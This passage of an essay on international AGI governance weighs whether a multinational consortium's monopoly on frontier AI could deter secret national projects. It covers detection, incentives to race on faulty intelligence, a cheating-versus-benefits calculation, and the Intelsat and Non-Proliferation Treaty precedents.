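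Friendly countries may not want to depend on the consortium either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. It argues that "bridge powers" could build frontier AI together, and need to do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and national security. Monitors wouldn't have to search for this project, because it would be open. But a strict monopoly would forbid it, and countries that cared enough about independence might continue in secret.

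Forethought suggests that democratic allies could threaten to start their own AGI program to persuade the United States to share control. The threat works only if they could carry it out, and an ally that can build frontier AI could also build it secretly after joining the consortium.

### When a report gives a reason to speed up

Halt treaty members who suspect cheating have to restart their frontier projects if they want to race. A consortium already has a frontier project running, so it can respond to a rumor by speeding that project up.

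Suppose the consortium wants a two-year lead to last ten years. If it thinks the fastest plausible rival has *f* = 0.3, it can move at 0.1. If an intelligence report raises that estimate to 0.6, the consortium has to move at 0.4, four times as fast. If the report is wrong, the consortium has given up most of its caution to stay ahead of a rival that doesn't exist.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to slow a project down, even after a feared rival turns out to be far behind. Fear of a German bomb helped start the project, but in late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Work continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds.

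It also matters who judges whether a rival exists. *Taking control* would have MAGIC both build AI and prevent illegal projects. People who wanted to move faster would then work for the organization making that judgment. A separate inspectorate would at least avoid this conflict of interest, because it would have no research program of its own.

Forethought's voting rules would make it easier for the consortium to speed up its own work than to punish a country for cheating. Punishing a country is a "major decision", which takes two-thirds of the votes and, in the fuller version of the rules, the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The size of the next training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could set it with its own majority. It could respond to an ambiguous report by speeding up without convincing its partners, as long as it stayed within a safety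 policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved.

Under the multi-sovereign proposal, individual states could also attack computing facilities if other measures failed. This would again create the risk of a strike based on weak evidence, with more governments able to make that mistake.

### Can shared benefits replace detection?

Defenders of a consortium argue that countries have less reason to cheat if they already get most of what they want. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. These countries could also use some of the consortium's models, trade in AI products and receive promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific discoveries such as new medicines to come first, which would cost little or nothing to share with one more country.

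A simple calculation shows what such benefits can do. Let *B* be the value of the benefits, *W* the extra gain from a successful secret project and *q* the chance that others catch it in time. A cheater who gets caught loses both, while one who succeeds keeps both. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

*B* > *W* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

Suppose the threat of losing the consortium's benefits is the only thing that keeps a country honest. With an 80% chance of detection, those benefits need to be worth only a quarter of what the country could gain by cheating. With a 20% chance, they need to be worth four times that gain. If the chance is zero, no amount is enough, because the country keeps collecting its share while it builds.

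Sharing benefits could still discourage secret projects without detection by reducing *W*. A country that wants its own AI mainly because it fears domination has less to gain from a secret project if it trusts the consortium's promises. This is probably the best argument for sharing, but it requires the country to believe that a group with overwhelming power will keep its word for decades.

Intelsat is the main historical evidence. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the consortium kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small.

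But Intelsat's members had few alternatives. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but found that their technology wasn't good enough. The Soviet Union was also behind in communications satellites, and most of its long-distance calls were domestic. Once other countries could build their own systems, many did. Intelsat faced domestic competitors in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, even though new agreements in 1973 had capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Armed forces set up separate classified systems. Intelsat therefore shows that countries will join a shared project when they can't build their own, but not that shared benefits will keep more capable countries from building rivals.

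The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a bargain closer to the one a consortium would need. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons program also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how much sharing technology contributed.

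Sharing can also help a country cheat. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, before the treaty existed, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. An AI consortium could reduce this danger by giving outsiders medicines and limited access to models while withholding chips and training methods, but countries that want independence may value the chips and methods most.

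A narrower monopoly might give countries less reason to hide AI projects. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Its draft treaty would let members train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the consortium approved and inspectors could confirm that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly reserves only very high-risk AI for an international laboratory.

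Countries could then keep much of their AI industry, which should make the monopoly easier to accept. But they would also keep large, lawful data centers where they could hide a forbidden project. Inspectors would have to judge what each model could do, the same difficulty as with MAIM's red line. Forethought itself is unsure whether such a limit is technically feasible.
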